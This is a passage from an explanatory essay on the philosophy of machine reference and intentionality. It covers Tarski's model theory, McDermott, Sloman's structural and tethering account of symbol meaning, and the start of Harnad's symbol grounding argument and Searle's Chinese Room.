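# How internal machine states can refer to the world: structural correspondence, causal links and the indeterminacy that remains

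## What it means to interpret a machine's internal states

An internal state of a machine is a stored symbol, a data structure or a pattern of activation that the machine's other processes can use. Engineers usually describe such states as being about something. For example, one entry in a robot's memory stands for the kitchen and another for the number of chairs in it. Philosophers call this *intentionality*, and they disagree over whether machine states have it and over what determines what a particular state is about. Some answers draw on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski, who exactly defined reference and truth for formal languages in the 1930s. The philosopher Aaron Sloman began adapting those ideas to machines in 1971. In his view, the structure of a system of symbols limits what the symbols could be about, and sensing and acting limit it further but never remove all ambiguity.

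### The semantic linkage problem

In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, a 1985 conference paper, Sloman used the term "semantic linkage problem" for the question of how a person or a machine can take one thing as referring to another. AI programs of the time that read stories or interpreted images often translated their input into an internal notation, and Sloman objected that this only postpones the question. Suppose a program turns "the kitchen is next to the hall" into NEXT(K, H). If K is only a mark to the program, the program is hardly better off than a filing cabinet, which contains information without understanding it. Translating K into another symbol raises the same question about that symbol. To avoid an endless series of translations, some symbols must have meaning for the machine without being translated.

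A direct causal connection between a symbol and its object cannot be a requirement for all reference, because the object may be far away, long dead or imaginary. Sloman saw why a physical link is still an appealing way to stop the chain, because anyone who uses a symbol to refer to a thing seems to need some other way of relating to that thing. He added that work on formal semantics, the field that Tarski's definitions founded, ignored this problem.

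### Derived and original meaning

Some things get their meaning from outside themselves. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a line of ink about Napoleon's exile to Elba. The ink is about Napoleon because people with beliefs about him use such sentences to communicate. Philosophers call this *derived* meaning. The beliefs themselves seem to be about Napoleon without anyone interpreting them, and this is called *original* meaning.

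An encyclopedia has only derived meaning. If someone loads its text into a computer and adds a question-answering program, a naive user may feel that someone is answering, but on the usual view the meaning still comes from the people who built the system and use it. The usual view of a chess computer is the same, although it has a goal of sorts and some of its states track the position on the board.

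Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the point with a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a state, Q, which its owners read as "quarter received". Certain slugs also produce Q, which the owners count as a mistake. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas. American mints struck these coins from quarter stock, and standard vending machines cannot distinguish the ones minted between 1966 and 1984 from quarters. In Panama, a quarter-balboa produces Q correctly, and an American quarter produces it by mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the purposes of the people using it have, and those purposes determine what counts as an error.

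Philosophers disagree about how deep the distinction goes. John Searle, the best-known critic of machine understanding, relies on it. Dennett and Haugeland think that on the most promising theories, even human thoughts will have no special, original kind of meaning. Still, the distinction separates two questions about a robot: what the engineers mean by K, and whether K means anything for the robot. The engineers can answer the first, but their answer does not settle the second, which is the linkage problem. Sloman thought that even an ordinary computer has a little meaning of its own, because a memory address makes the machine's activity involve one particular location, however people read the address.

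### Tarski's definitions

In the early 1930s many scientifically minded philosophers thought that notions such as truth and denotation had no legitimate place in science, as Hartry Field recalls in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972). Tarski set out to make them exact. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, summarises the result with few formulas. A good definition of truth must imply every statement on the pattern of "the sentence 'snow is white' is true if, and only if, snow is white". In present-day terms the apparatus has these parts:

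- The *domain* is the collection of things under discussion.
- A *name* designates one thing in the domain.
- A *predicate* applies to some of the things in the domain and not to others. A predicate for a relation, such as "x is greater than y", applies to pairs.
- *Satisfaction* links things to expressions with blanks in them. Snow satisfies "x is white". For compound expressions there are rules: a thing satisfies "x is white or x is cold" just when it satisfies one half or the other, or both.
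- A sentence has no free blanks left, so it makes no difference which things one tries in them. Either everything satisfies it or nothing does. It is *true* in the first case and false in the second.

We define truth using satisfaction because some complex sentences are not built from simpler sentences. "Every room has a door" is built from "x has a door", which is neither true nor false until x stands for a particular thing.

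An *interpretation* specifies the domain, what each name designates and what each predicate applies to. Logicians call an interpretation a *model* of a set of sentences if every sentence in the set is true under it. Engineers use the word in nearly the opposite way, for a description or replica of something else. In logic, the model consists of the things themselves, with labels attached, and the sentences describe them.

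Take a cleaning robot that stores three names, g1, g2 and g3, one relation symbol, D, and four sentences:

- D(g1, g2)
- D(g2, g3)
- not D(g1, g3)
- for every x and y, if D(x, y) then D(y, x)

The robot works in a flat with a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom in a row. One door joins the kitchen to the hall and another joins the hall to the bedroom. Three possible interpretations:

| Reading | Domain | g1 | g2 | g3 | D(x, y) | Result |
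|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builders' | the three rooms | kitchen | hall | bedroom | a door joins x and y | all four true |
| Shuffled | the three rooms | hall | kitchen | bedroom | a door joins x and y | two false |
| Numerical | the numbers 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | x and y differ by exactly 1 | all four true |

Under the builders' reading, the first sentence is true because g1 designates the kitchen, g2 designates the hall, and D applies to that pair. The shuffled reading makes the second sentence false, since no door joins the kitchen to the bedroom, and the third false, since a door does join the hall to the bedroom. The numerical reading has nothing to do with rooms, yet it makes every sentence true, because 1 and 2 differ by one, 2 and 3 differ by one, 1 and 3 do not, and the order of the two numbers never matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls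 an interpretation that makes a sentence true but gets its meaning wrong an "unintended model".

### Isomorphism, homomorphism and symmetry

The numerical reading works because the rooms and the numbers have the same pattern. If we assign 1 to the kitchen, 2 to the hall and 3 to the bedroom, two rooms share a door exactly when their numbers differ by one. This assignment is an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one mapping that preserves every relation in both directions. Given an isomorphism, we can reassign the names from one structure to the other, and every sentence in the robot's notation keeps its truth value.

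A *homomorphism* is looser. It maps related things to related things, but it may map several things to the same one. Suppose a cleaning schedule has only two categories, "end room" and "passage", with a link between them. The kitchen and the bedroom both map to "end room", and the hall maps to "passage". Each door in the flat still has a matching link in the schedule. But the schedule doesn't distinguish the kitchen from the bedroom, so nobody could work out from it how many rooms the flat has.

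Swapping the kitchen and the bedroom while leaving the hall in place preserves the pattern of doors. A mapping like this, which takes a structure to itself, is called a *symmetry*, or automorphism. It yields another model of the four sentences, in which g1 designates the bedroom and g3 the kitchen. This model has the right domain and relation, but the two names have swapped rooms. Of the six ways to assign the three names to different rooms, two make all four sentences true. A further sentence can rule out the swapped model. Suppose a new predicate T applies to rooms with a tap, the only tap is in the kitchen, and the machine stores T(g1) and not T(g3). The numerical model still works after this addition, because T can apply to 1 on that reading.

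Real computers contain a symmetry of this kind. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", as the manual says, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes "and". If we instead read 1 as "false" and 0 as "true", the same circuit outputs "false" only when both inputs are "false", which is how "or" behaves. Sloman pointed out that swapping "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" works throughout propositional logic, so the formal manipulations fit both readings equally well. He looked for a difference between the readings in what a machine does with its stored statements, for instance whether it checks them and rejects the ones that fail.

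A symbol system does not refer to something merely because the two are isomorphic. Isomorphism is a relation between two structures that holds equally in both directions, and it is different from interpretation. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, illustrates this with two games. In the first, a familiar solitaire game, the player jumps pegs over one another on a board with 33 holes until a single peg remains in the centre. In the second, the player has 33 dominoes and moves them three at a time between two baskets, according to the letters and numerals on them. The games look different, but every position in one has a unique counterpart in the other. Their starting positions and legal moves also correspond, yet neither game is about the other.

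A Tarskian interpretation maps symbols to things, and the symbols need not share any form with the things. In the robot's memory, g1 comes before g2 in the string "D(g1, g2)", but neither room comes first in the flat. "Not D(g1, g3)" has more characters than "D(g1, g3)", but it is true because there is no door between the two rooms. The fourth sentence is a single string, and its truth depends on all nine ordered pairs of rooms. A floor plan does share some of its form with the flat, which may make it easier to use, but the sentences don't need that resemblance to be true.

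### McDermott's demand for denotation

AI researchers of the 1970s invented many notations for storing knowledge, but often gave a symbol little explanation beyond an English-looking name. In *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, McDermott (1978) asked them to follow Tarski's approach to logic by stating what each primitive symbol denotes and giving rules that determine the meaning of every larger expression from the meanings of its parts.

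McDermott's example is PTRANS, a symbol for physical transfer. We can define a PTRANS expression as true exactly when the first thing it names has at some time moved the second from the third to the fourth. Proposed rules of inference can then be tested for soundness, meaning that they never lead from truth to falsehood. The rule that if x has transferred y to v, then y has at some time been at v is sound. Another rule aims to capture the idea that nothing moves unless something moves it. It says that if y has been somewhere other than v, and x never moved it to v, then y has never been at v. This rule is unsound. If a cup started out on the shelf and then went to the table, and no one ever moved it to the shelf, the rule wrongly implies that the cup was never on the shelf. McDermott attributed the failure to the notation, which had no way to mention particular times.

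Without such a discipline, errors can stay hidden. In the AMORD system, which McDermott otherwise admired, users could define a symbol SHOW, apparently meaning that the system is interested in whether something is true. He imagined an insurance company adding a perverse rule that if anyone is interested in John Doe's health, the system cancels his policy. A clerk then asks whose health is bad. The question contains a variable in place of a name, the variable matches John Doe, and the system cancels his policy. Since nobody had specified what SHOW denotes when its subject contains a variable, nobody could have determined in advance whether the rule was sound. McDermott was harsher on KRL, a knowledge representation language by Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd, which he called a "castle in air" because no one could tell whether two of its expressions conflicted.

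McDermott expected colleagues to reply that the only test of a program is whether it works. He answered that people must also understand it, because no practical program is ever finished and those who add rules later need to know that they are not breaking the earlier ones. He granted that people do not have Tarskian semantics in their heads, and said that nobody proposed to put it in a robot's head either. It is a tool for the people who analyse the notation. Meeting the 1978 demand therefore clarifies only derived meaning. The designer knows exactly what PTRANS is supposed to mean, but the linkage problem remains unsolved.

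### From many models to the intended one

Model theory separates the interpretations that make a set of sentences true from those that do not, but it gives no way to choose among the ones that do. We can call the numerical reading of the robot's sentences "unintended" only because we already know from the builders that the sentences are about rooms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, model-theoretic semantics describes the meanings of sentences in a natural language but does not give them those meanings. A structure, in the logician's sense, includes labels that tie its objects to the right expressions, and the logician supplies those labels.

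Linguists have had a version of this argument about human speakers. Glanzberg (2014), in *What Model Theory Does, and Does Not Do*, recounts an objection by the philosopher Ernest Lepore that knowing when a sentence is true *in a model* is not knowing what it means, since this leaves open what its words refer to. Requiring speakers to know which model is the intended one doesn't help, because they would need an enormous amount of factual information about the world. Glanzberg replies that semanticists do specify reference, with statements such as "'Ann' refers to Ann". But he concedes that anyone who already understands a word learns nothing new about it from such a statement. The robot's case is worse, because "'g1' designates the kitchen" links the symbol to a room through the English word "kitchen", which helps a reader of English but not the robot.

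Truth alone might be enough to choose between interpretations of a machine's symbols. Haugeland imagined finding a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷", which are gibberish when read in the ordinary way. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen symbols among their usual meanings, and most of them only produce more gibberish. One scheme he tried turns that string into "9÷9=8" and makes every sample output false. Under another, the string becomes "1+1=2" and all the samples are true. Haugeland thought the true outputs were a strong reason to prefer the second scheme, because it supports predictions. If the machine starts to print "7401", the scheme reads this as "9−6=", so we can predict that the next symbol will be "x", which stands for three.

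Haugeland was right that a true reading of a rich set of outputs is rare and worth having. But there can be more than one such reading, as the three rooms show on a small scale. He held that truth is a sufficient standard only in logic and mathematics. Elsewhere, he thought, an interpretation has to make sense of what a system does, and he knew of no satisfactory account of what making sense is.

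McDermott returned to the matter in his 1983 conference panel statement for Sloman and McDermott's *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Attribute Meanings to Symbols?* He described a robot that stores CAR-COMING when a car approaches, infers that it should jump, and jumps. He wrote that saying the robot's symbols have an interpretation means only that one exists in the mathematical sense. The interpretation is outside the robot's head and plays no part in how the robot works. Any interesting system has infinitely many models. In one of them, CAR-COMING means that rice pudding is present, and the conclusion that the robot should jump means that McDermott's mother is standing on her head.

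To exclude such readings, McDermott added three conditions that are not part of model theory. What the sensors write into memory must usually be true, the inferences must tend to lead from truths to truths, and the effectors must tend to carry out the actions that the interpretation assigns to their instructions. The rice-pudding reading fails because pudding does not reliably appear when the sensors store CAR-COMING. McDermott expected every robot to have a "standard sound interpretation" that meets all three conditions, though he offered no proof. He also noticed that the conditions are loose because they concern only what components usually do, so many variants of the standard interpretation would probably meet them too. He set these variants aside as unimportant.

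## The view that structure supplies meaning and causal links sharpen it

McDermott placed the interpretation of a robot's symbols outside the robot and treated it as a tool for engineers. Sloman wanted to explain what meaning symbols could have for the robot itself. On his view, the way a machine organises and uses its symbols already gives them some meaning, because it limits what they could be about. Sensors, motors and messages from others then make that meaning more definite. He worked on this view for over thirty years and changed parts of it.

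### Pictures and formulas

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that some strategy would achieve its goal. Sloman (1971) objected in *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence* that their idea of a formal language was too narrow. People also reason with maps, diagrams and scale models, and he thought an efficient robot might need to do the same.

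He contrasted two ways the parts of a complex representation contribute to what the whole represents. In an *analogical* representation, the parts stand for parts of the subject, and their properties and relations stand for properties and relations in the subject. On a floor plan of the robot's flat, one patch stands for the kitchen, another stands for the hall, and the gap in the line between them stands for the door. *Fregean* representations, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, work by applying function signs to argument signs. In "the brother of the wife of Tom", the sign "the wife of" applies to "Tom", and "the brother of" applies to the result. Although "Tom" is part of the phrase, Tom is not part of the man it refers to. At most, the structure of the phrase matches the procedure for finding that man, which starts with Tom, goes to his wife and then to her brother.

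An analogical representation need not be isomorphic to its subject, as Sloman's own example of a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene shows. When one mark is above another on the paper, the upper mark depicts something higher if both belong to a wall, something further away if they belong to the floor, and something nearer if they belong to the ceiling. Equal distances on the paper can also stand for different distances in the scene, depending on where they are. An isomorphism would have to match "above" with a single relation, and no ordinary spatial relation fits all three cases. Someone could invent a relation that means "higher" for walls and "further" for floors, but to apply it they would already have to know which parts of the picture show walls and which show floors. A program that interprets such a picture may therefore have to list the possible readings of each part and search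 for a combination that makes sense as a whole.

So a representation can owe its meaning to its structure without being a copy of anything. Sloman also showed that we can reason validly with such structures. Suppose circle A stands for the men in a room, B for the students and C for the redheads. One diagram has A inside B, another has B and C apart, and a third has A and C apart. Whether each diagram is accurate depends on who is in the room, but if the first two are accurate, the third must be as well. More generally, Sloman held that an inference from some representations to another is valid if their structures and the rules for interpreting them guarantee that the conclusion represents every situation that all the premises represent. Logical validity is the special case in which the representations are sentences. This extends the idea behind Tarski's models beyond logic, since diagrams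 and data structures can also restrict the situations that fit them.

Fregean languages are general, because an arbitrary name can stand for anything and the same rules of grammar serve politics, music and chemistry. But many of their well-formed expressions, such as "the largest prime number", denote nothing. Pictures of impossible objects are harder to produce, so a search through pictures wastes less effort on impossible cases. Small changes to a picture also tend to correspond to small changes in the scene. A robot can find a way around a fence by bending a line on its map until the line no longer crosses the fence. When a table moves, the robot can shift one mark on the map, whereas a list of sentences giving the table's distance from everything else would need many corrections.

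Sloman thought that some notations are partly Fregean and partly analogical. The instructions of a computer program are largely Fregean, but their order on the page mostly matches the order in which the machine carries them out. Similarly, a program that stores people's names in order of height can search them as if along a scale, even though the names are arbitrary.

### Reference inside a computer

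The floor plan may limit what the robot's symbols could be about, but so far only the builders have interpreted it. In 1985 Sloman looked for the simplest cases in which a symbol refers to something for the machine, and he found them inside ordinary computers. He gave a rough formula for each type of meaning, where U is the machine that uses a symbol S:

| What S does for U | Condition |
|---|---|
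| refers to an object, property or relation O | S makes U's activities relate to or involve O |
| denotes an action A | S makes U do A |
| refers to a number | S belongs to a class of symbols that U handles in the way typical of counting and adding |
| means that P is the case | in certain contexts, S causes U to do certain things only if P is the case |

When a machine executes an instruction to copy the contents of location 204 to location 310, the pattern for "copy" determines which operation it performs, and the two addresses determine which memory locations it uses. Nobody has to read the patterns for this to happen. Sloman thought commands were the basic form of meaning in computers, since even an expression that denotes something is often an instruction to compute a value.

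The formula for objects is too broad, because the copying also involves the machine's clock and power supply, and "204" refers to neither. Sloman remarks that addresses direct a process to *specific* parts of the system, which suggests a repair. Changing the address changes which location takes part in the copying, but it doesn't change the clock. On this reading, S refers to whatever part of the activity varies with S.

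Numbers have no location and cannot cause anything, so no causal link can connect a symbol to a number. A symbol refers to the number three solely because of how the machine uses it, for example to count the passes through a loop, to pick out an item in a list or to move three places along in memory. Sloman compared this with a young child's grasp of number words, which he described as a memorised sequence that the child uses in counting.

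Sloman's formula for facts does not easily account for mistakes. In Dennett and Haugeland's soft-drink machine, both quarters and certain slugs produce state Q, which leads the machine to deliver a drink. If Q means "quarter received" only if it has this effect when a quarter is present and not otherwise, then a single slug that yields a drink shows that Q means something else, perhaps "quarter or slug". Because the formula includes the phrase "in certain contexts", we could reply by restricting it to contexts in which the coin detector is working properly. But Sloman did not explain what makes a context proper. Philosophers who appeal to a state's function try to supply that standard.

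### Understanding as a cluster of capacities

A machine that meets one of these conditions still does very little of what people do with symbols. Sloman listed thirteen features of a user who understands symbols, including building complex symbols from simpler ones, drawing inferences, noticing and correcting errors in stored information, extending the language, using symbols to form goals, and using one symbol for several purposes. If the cleaning robot has an expression for "the hall door is open", for example, it can store the expression as a fact, test it as a question before setting off, or adopt it as a goal and push the door. The expression has the same form and content each time, and only its use makes it an assertion, a question or an instruction.

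Ordinary computers of the time already had several of these features, and AI planning programs had more, but neither had motives of their own. Information matters to people because it bears on their desires and preferences. Sloman thought a machine would need mechanisms for generating and comparing goals before information could matter to it in the same way. Without them, he wrote, a machine might understand well enough to be a slavish servant, but it could not take on jobs that need drive and creativity, such as managing a large company or minding children.

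Different people, animals and machines have different subsets of the thirteen features. Sloman thought it pointless to ask which subset amounts to *real* understanding, because the everyday word is not precise enough to settle it. In the paper's abstract, he therefore described the dispute over whether machines really understand as one about definitions. He thought an ethical question would remain about how to treat such machines.

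Sloman did not think that behaving in the right way was enough for understanding, so he wanted to judge machines by their design as well as their performance. A programmer with extraordinary foresight could anticipate every question in a test and store the answers in a huge table. The machine would pass by looking them up, but it might fail badly on the first question the programmer did not foresee. No finite set of tests can reveal whether a machine works this way, so we have to know how it produces its answers.

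Searle had compared a computer that simulates understanding to one that simulates a storm, which makes nobody wet. Sloman replied that the cases differ because a robot may obey people's commands, answer their questions and teach them things, much as someone who understands would. If anyone found this insufficient, he challenged them to describe exactly what was missing. The challenge is a difficulty for critics who cannot name a missing capacity, but it does not help to decide *what* a given symbol refers to. Even if a robot had all thirteen features, its builders could still disagree about whether g1 stands for the kitchen, the air inside it or the part of the floor that needs cleaning.

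### From axioms to feedback loops

A computer can reach every location in its memory, but its sensors give it only partial evidence about a kitchen, so it can never fully verify what it stores about the room. To explain how it could still refer to the kitchen, Sloman borrowed a solution from the philosophy of science, where people had asked how words for unobservable things such as electrons get their meaning. A theory can introduce new terms without defining them explicitly, because its axioms partly define them *implicitly* by limiting what could make all the axioms true. In Euclidean geometry, for example, the axioms restrict what "point", "line" and "intersects" could mean.

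Sloman (2004), in *Varieties of Meaning*, illustrated this with chess. A set of axioms could describe the possible arrangements of pieces on an eight-by-eight board, the legal moves, the starting position and the positions that count as wins or draws. These axioms would exclude many games, including draughts and noughts and crosses, but they would still fit chess played with wooden pieces, chess played by post, or any other process with the same pattern of positions and moves.

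Colour words are a less mathematical example. In the 1985 paper Sloman suggested that a person blind from birth may attach nearly the same meanings to them as a sighted person does, because they have many connections with words that both understand, such as "surface", "edge" and "stripe". Sloman (2002), in *Getting meaning off the ground*, conjectured that someone who already has concepts for the texture and warmth of surfaces may need only a few extra parameters to form concepts of colour. He used the case to argue against the theory that all simple concepts come from experience of their instances, and even a partial understanding of colour is enough for that argument. The stronger claim that blind people have most of what they need to understand colour would require a way of measuring how much they have, which he did not offer.

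Robots and vision programs often contain data structures and procedures instead of axioms. Sloman argued that such structures and procedures can also restrict meaning. If a machine uses its data structures to guide its actions and predict the results, they limit the kinds of environment that could "coherently close the feedback loops".

Suppose the cleaning robot is in the hall of the three-room flat, and its stored plan puts the room with the tap behind the left-hand door. It sends a command to its wheels, goes through that door and checks for a tap. If the plan is right, the signal from its sensor matches the prediction, and the robot can keep using the plan. In a flat with that room on the right, the prediction fails. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 made all the stored sentences true in the numerical reading, but they cannot take part in this cycle, because numbers do not respond to commands or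 send signals. Acting on the plan therefore rules out that reading, which the sentences alone could not do.

However, the cycle does not single out one flat, because another flat with the same layout would complete it equally well, as would a simulator that sent the same signals to the robot's sensors. Sloman acknowledged that constraints of this kind, like axioms, may allow more than one model.

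### What causal links add

Two flats with the same layout might fit the robot's plan equally well, but its actual causal connections favour the one it is in. The feedback loop restricts the kinds of environment that would fit, while these connections tie the robot to a particular environment of that kind. Sloman relied on both constraints in 1985, although he did not separate them so sharply.

Sloman illustrated the value of actual connections with two programs. P1 controls television cameras and mechanical arms, and communicates with people through a screen terminal. P2 has only the terminal, and its program is the same as P1's without the parts for interacting with the cameras and arms. P1 can learn about the world by looking or asking, while P2 can only ask. Sloman held that P2 can still think about the same world as P1, much as a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen is able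 to. Palaeontologists are in a similar position when they discuss animals that died out before people existed. A fossil is an indirect causal link to such an animal, and a conversation at a terminal is an indirect link to whatever the other speaker has seen.

The example shows how a machine could refer to things it has never sensed. It does not show that a community of speakers could refer to things without any sensing, because P2 depends on someone else who has seen the things under discussion. P2 also has internal symbols and procedures rich enough to support cameras and arms. Sloman made this a condition, so a program with a less rich internal structure might be unable to refer to such things.

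If we also cut P2's terminal cable, P2 has no source of information about the world. In 1985 Sloman thought that such a thinker could have only general thoughts about some possible world, of the form "there is something that is such and such". It could think that there is a place with three rooms in a row and a tap in one of them, but not about *this* flat. He held that a thinker needs some causal link to refer to a particular physical object, such as the Tower of London, or to a physical property found in our world, such as magnetism. The link may be very indirect, and in his view even the best links reduce ambiguity without removing it.

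### Tethering

Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols get their meaning "from the ground up", starting with the senses. Sloman reversed the order, arguing that a system of symbols and procedures first gives its symbols an abstract and rather indefinite meaning, which links to sensors and motors then make more definite. He later called this combination of structure and causal links "symbol attachment". In a note from August 2005, he reports that Jackie Chappell persuaded him to change the term to "symbol tethering".

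A tether holds an existing structure in place and need not touch every part of it. The robot's two sentences about the tap rule out the reading that swaps the kitchen and the bedroom, provided that T applies to rooms with a tap. A detector that responds to taps can tie T to those rooms. The detector responds to nothing in the hall or the bedroom, but it helps determine which symbols stand for them because the stored sentences connect those symbols to g1.

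A link of this kind does not have to define the symbol. Sloman's example was electric current. Physicists can explain the term by describing a measuring device and how to use it in a circuit. They may later replace the device with a better one, after finding fault with it, and still be measuring current. This makes sense if most of the meaning of "current" comes from the theory that contains it. Similarly, an engineer could replace the robot's visual tap detector with one that listens for running water, and T could still mean that a room has a tap.

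Sloman traced the idea to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had introduced "meaning postulates" to explain terms such as "soluble". A meaning postulate states how a new term relates to older ones without defining it completely. One such postulate is that something soluble in water would dissolve if someone put it in water and stirred. Later postulates can narrow the term's meaning. Sloman extended this idea from sentences to the whole system of structures and mechanisms in a machine or an animal, though he said he did not know whether Carnap would have approved.

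Animals gave Sloman a reason to think that some of this apparatus exists before experience. A deer can run with the herd and avoid unfamiliar rocks within minutes of its birth, which is too soon for it to have learned the necessary concepts from examples. Sloman proposed that the deer's genes supply structures that fit certain kinds of terrain and exclude others, and that links to its eyes and legs tie those structures to the terrain in front of it. The deer shows that an animal can have useful internal structure from birth, but it is weaker evidence that the structure had meaning before there were any links, because evolution shaped the deer's ancestors while they were seeing and running.

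Sloman answered that a mechanism's origin is irrelevant to what it does now. If a random series of events assembled an exact copy of the deer, the copy would have the same internal states and could use them in the same way. Theories that base meaning on a state's evolutionary history reject this argument, and the example alone does not refute them.

The talks also widened what counts as structure. Sloman wrote that in many simple organisms, meaning depends on the architecture of the whole system and how it interacts with the environment, and no part of the system resembles a theory. An insect may carry information about its surroundings only in its current pattern of neural activity, so the information is lost when the cause of that activity stops. Such patterns can blend or add together, but the insect cannot store one and later combine it with others to make a plan. Organisms that plan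 ahead need lasting structures that they can copy, take apart and recombine.

This extension makes the view less precise. Tarski's definitions determine exactly when a sentence is true under an interpretation, so we can check whether a set of sentences excludes a given interpretation. Neither the 1985 paper nor the talks contain a comparable definition for a pattern of activation. Until someone states what makes an environment a "model" of such a pattern, the claim that the pattern limits its possible models is only an analogy with logic.

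### How much structure could do alone

The importance Sloman gave to causal links changed over time. He called a 1986 conference paper *Reference without causal links*, and by 2004 he held that structure can in principle be enough to determine reference. The philosopher P. F. Strawson had argued that causal connections are necessary, because somewhere in the universe there could always be a duplicate of whatever a description fits. Sloman reported McCarthy's reply that the more complex a theory becomes, the less likely it is that anything else happens to fit it. He added that reference doesn't require a guarantee of uniqueness, because if only one thing in fact fits the theory, the theory refers to it.

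This seems to contradict his statement in 1985 that reference to the Tower of London needs a causal link. The two claims might be compatible if they answer different questions. A causal link may make a thinker's symbols about our universe, and a detailed description could then pick out one tower within it. But he does not make that distinction explicit in the 2004 talk, and without it the later claim is bolder.

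McCarthy's reply works against physical duplicates, because a second flat with the same three rooms is quite likely but one that also has the same furniture, scratches and stains is very unlikely. The reply does not rule out the numerical reading, because numbers can reproduce the pattern of the flat however much the robot stores about it. To exclude that reading, we have to require that the symbols stand for physical things and ordinary relations such as sharing a door, and adding more sentences of the same kind cannot impose this requirement.

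Hayes, whose work with McCarthy had prompted Sloman's 1971 paper, pursued an idea similar to the structural half of Sloman's view, with logic as his main notation. In his naive physics manifestos of 1979 and 1985, he urged AI researchers to write down as axioms much of what people know about everyday objects, liquids and movement. A small set of axioms has many trivial models that nobody intended. Hayes thought that a broad and densely connected set would force its models to be more like the everyday world.

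The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport went further than either of them. He argued, against Searle, that syntax can be enough for semantics. A machine can hold both a word and an internal representation of what the word is about. The relation between them is then among the machine's own symbols, and a program can work with it like any other. Rapaport thought that people are in the same position, since they too deal with the world through internal representations. This may explain how a machine *uses* meanings. But adding more relations among representations only makes the structure richer, and doesn't explain why one representation is about the kitchen and another about the hall. Sloman, by contrast, expects links to the outside world to reduce the remaining ambiguity.

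When Sloman claimed that structure gives meaning, he meant structure within a working architecture that perceives, plans or controls something. Wind can arrange fallen leaves in patterns, but he would not call the leaves symbols, because no system uses the patterns for anything.

### Meanings that stay open

If axioms and links only partly define a symbol, some sentences containing it will be neither definitely true nor definitely false. Suppose the robot's builders train it on hinged doors and then move it to a flat where an open archway joins two rooms. The robot's stored sentences and its detector may not settle whether D applies to the archway. The builders could add a rule that counts archways as doors or one that excludes them, and either would be consistent with everything the robot has done so far. Sloman thought that this openness is unavoidable in any language for describing an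 external world from partial evidence. He added that in a sufficiently complex machine it would even affect the language the machine uses to describe its own internal states.

Sloman did not regard openness as a defect, since it lets concepts develop as knowledge grows. When a new postulate changes a term, we can say that the term has a new meaning. Sloman suggested that we can also say it has kept the same meaning and that this meaning has changed, as a river changes while remaining the same river.

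People with different experiences still understand each other most of the time. Sloman attributed this to similar ways of reasoning beyond the evidence, which probably come from shared biology and social life. He warned that agreement is not guaranteed and that people may not notice for some time when it is missing. Machines might lack these shared constraints on reasoning. He concluded that designers who want machines to communicate with people will have to understand these constraints and how they work.

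McDermott also thought that contact with an object makes less difference than people suppose. In the 1983 panel by Sloman and McDermott, he imagined someone who returns from twenty years on a desert island and hears everyone blame a man named Reagan for their troubles. At first the castaway feels that he knows only a name. After he learns some facts and sees Reagan on television, he feels that he knows *who* Reagan is. McDermott considered the sharp difference between these feelings an illusion, because the castaway gathers information gradually and there is no exact point at which he becomes acquainted with Reagan. On Sloman's view, too, the difference is one of degree, and each new fact or link makes the reference more definite.

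A theory that deals in degrees needs a way to measure them. For the three-room flat, we can count the possible assignments. The sentences about doors leave two of the six, and the tap detector leaves one. These counts assume that the names stand for rooms and that D stands for sharing a door. Sloman gave no such figures for a realistic machine. He called his work on tethering "partly sketchy and conjectural" and asked for research into how links reduce indeterminacy in different architectures.

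Sloman's disagreement with Harnad depends on the results of such measurements. If structure leaves an enormous range of interpretations and a few sensors remove nearly all of them, then meaning comes mainly from sensing, and Sloman's tethering is close to Harnad's grounding. But Sloman is right to put structure first if it rules out most of the candidates before any sensor is connected.

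## The view that causal contact with the world must come first

Harnad agrees with Sloman that a machine needs both symbols and sensors, but he thinks the symbols have no meaning until the sensors are connected, because a symbol's relations to other symbols lead only to more symbols. The cleaning robot gives his view some support, since its interactions with the flat could exclude the numerical reading that its stored sentences left open. If only causal contact can exclude such readings, it is natural to think that meaning starts with that contact.

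### The Chinese Room

In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a set of rule-books. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. As Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, explained in 1990, Searle's target was the claim that a computer able to keep this up for a lifetime would understand Chinese in the sense that people do. The argument has these steps:

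1. A computer program manipulates symbols only by their shape.
2. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
3. Searle could run the program and still not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Critics mostly attack step 2. They reply that Searle is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and the characters would still mean nothing to him. This has not ended the dispute, because no real person could memorise such rules and our intuitions about someone who had may be unreliable.

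Other critics proposed making the room the head of a robot with a camera and motors. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, reports general agreement that this does not help. Whether Searle receives sheets of paper or signals from a camera, he gets marks he does not understand. So the Chinese Room does not by itself support the causal view, because the argument, if it works at all, also works against a robot whose sensors merely deliver more symbols. Anyone who thinks sensing creates meaning has to explain what a sensor supplies besides more symbols.

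### Harnad's dictionary and his remedy

Harnad's own example was a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone using it to learn Chinese as a second language would go in circles from one unfamiliar string of characters to another. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not impossible, because people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world. But he thought nobody could learn a *first* language from the dictionary alone, and that a purely symbolic machine faces this harder task. The *symbol grounding problem* was his name for the question of how such a machine's symbols could have a meaning of their own.

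His solution has three layers, which he illustrated with horses and zebras:

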